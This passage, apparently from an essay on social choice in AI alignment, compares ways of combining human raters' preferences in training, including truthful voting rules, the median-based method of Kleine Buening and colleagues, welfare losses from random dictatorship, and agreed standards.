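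*Algorithmic Impact* finds additional truthful rules by assuming utilities are linear and the model faces many separate questions, each with two possible answers. The developer can then hold a vote on each question. A rater's vote affects only that question and can only make their preferred answer more likely, so they have no reason to misreport. Two such rules are majority rule on each question and random dictatorship, which gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the votes.

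The paper proves that one set of model parameters can reproduce the average effect of a random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so nobody has to pick a rater at random each time the model answers. RLHF itself has the same average effect if raters make no errors, the same mix of raters answers every question, and the model is trained and used on the same questions.

That seems to contradict the finding that one rater can manipulate preference training, but the two results assume that the developer uses the fitted rewards differently. *Algorithmic Impact* considers a model that gives each answer about as often as raters pick it, whereas the method that Kleine Buening and colleagues attack looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward. Raters can gain by exaggerating in the second case because a small change in the estimates can lead to a completely different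 policy.

#### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is a maximum-likelihood estimate:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight that person puts on each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

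Suppose five raters give caution weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. If the last rater claims a weight of 5 instead, the mean rises from 0.3 to 1.2, but the median stays at 0.3. The method is only approximately truthful because the weights are estimates. A rater's gain from lying is at most of order κ√(d/n), where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons per rater, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies.

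The guarantee assumes that the developer can adjust each feature independently, which fails for features that trade off, such as detail and brevity. Under further assumptions, the regret is at most of order

√(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n),

where κ* measures coverage of the best policy only. The second term grows with the number of raters, so ten times as many raters would each have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it constant. That is far from the single comparison per person assumed in much of the theory.

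The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. In the first tax example, ninety people prefer Technical by 0.05 and ten prefer Plain by 0.75. The median favours Technical even though the mean favours Plain, however many comparisons each person makes. So the guarantee can't cover populations as lopsided as this one.

### What truthfulness costs

A voting rule can lose utility even when raters answer honestly. For the political assistant, a random dictatorship would choose "Decline" 40% of the time, "Take a position" 35% and "Both sides" 25%. Its average utility would be 0.549, a regret of 0.226. Plurality loses more, but Borda and Copeland lose nothing if raters vote honestly.

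Drawing a ballot at random loses more utility when voters' tastes are independent. With 20 voters and five options, as in one of Smith's simulations, it captures about 22% of the possible gain, compared with 91% for an honest Borda count. Borda still captured 20% to 53% with Smith's strategic voters, so even widespread manipulation would usually have lost less utility than drawing a ballot to prevent it. With 100 voters, drawing a ballot captures only about 10%, because one voter's favourite is weak evidence of what the other 99 want.

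Armstrong and Mattei show that this is hard to avoid. They consider rules that choose an option with probability proportional to its points, all of which give voters no reason to misreport their preferences. When voters' tastes are independent, drawing a ballot at random gives the highest expected welfare of any of these rules, whichever power mean is used to measure welfare.

Voting rules may lose less on real preferences than in the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact* reports that random dictatorship lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare on data about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. In theory, random dictatorship's loss has no upper limit, because a small group may care intensely about something the majority mildly opposes. That pattern was not common enough in the four datasets to cause such a loss.

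How much a method needs to guard against lying depends on who the raters are. A paid worker who makes a few anonymous comparisons has little to gain from lying, and *Algorithmic Impact* treats manipulation as a minor problem for present chatbots. An organised campaign would have much more to gain in a public vote on a chatbot's political answers. Some researchers have designed payments that reward honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider these often impractical. For low-stakes questions, a method that uses honest answers well seems better than one that is immune to lies but discards most of the information raters give.

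### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would still object if every rater answered honestly. They doubt that stated preferences track welfare, and they argue that a single utility scale ignores values that a person cannot trade against each other. The second objection is one reason they favour negotiated standards instead.

The experiment about the sky shows the appeal of this. An assistant that explains science should not give a false answer, even if some users like it. A standard of accuracy would remove the two wrong answers before anyone compared the rest. It would also protect users who cannot tell that an answer is wrong, and whose ratings are therefore a poor guide to what benefits them.

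One reply is that a developer could use standards to decide which answers are acceptable and preference comparisons to choose their length or tone. *Algorithmic Impact* similarly maximises average utility only among policies that meet minimum requirements. But it defines those requirements by people's estimated utilities, so they don't answer the objection that such utilities miss something important.

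Halpern and colleagues argue that a list of principles for an AI system also comes from combining people's preferences, this time about principles, and that somebody must decide what to do when the principles conflict. If negotiation ends without agreement, the group needs a rule for choosing a standard, and that rule can lose utility in the same ways as any other.

Negotiation has one advantage over a ballot, because people can show how much they care by what they are willing to concede. The ten people who need plain explanations might accept the majority's wishes on several other matters to get them. But agreed standards still leave many cases open. The ninety and the ten could all agree to "Explain things clearly" and still disagree about which style of tax advice is clear.
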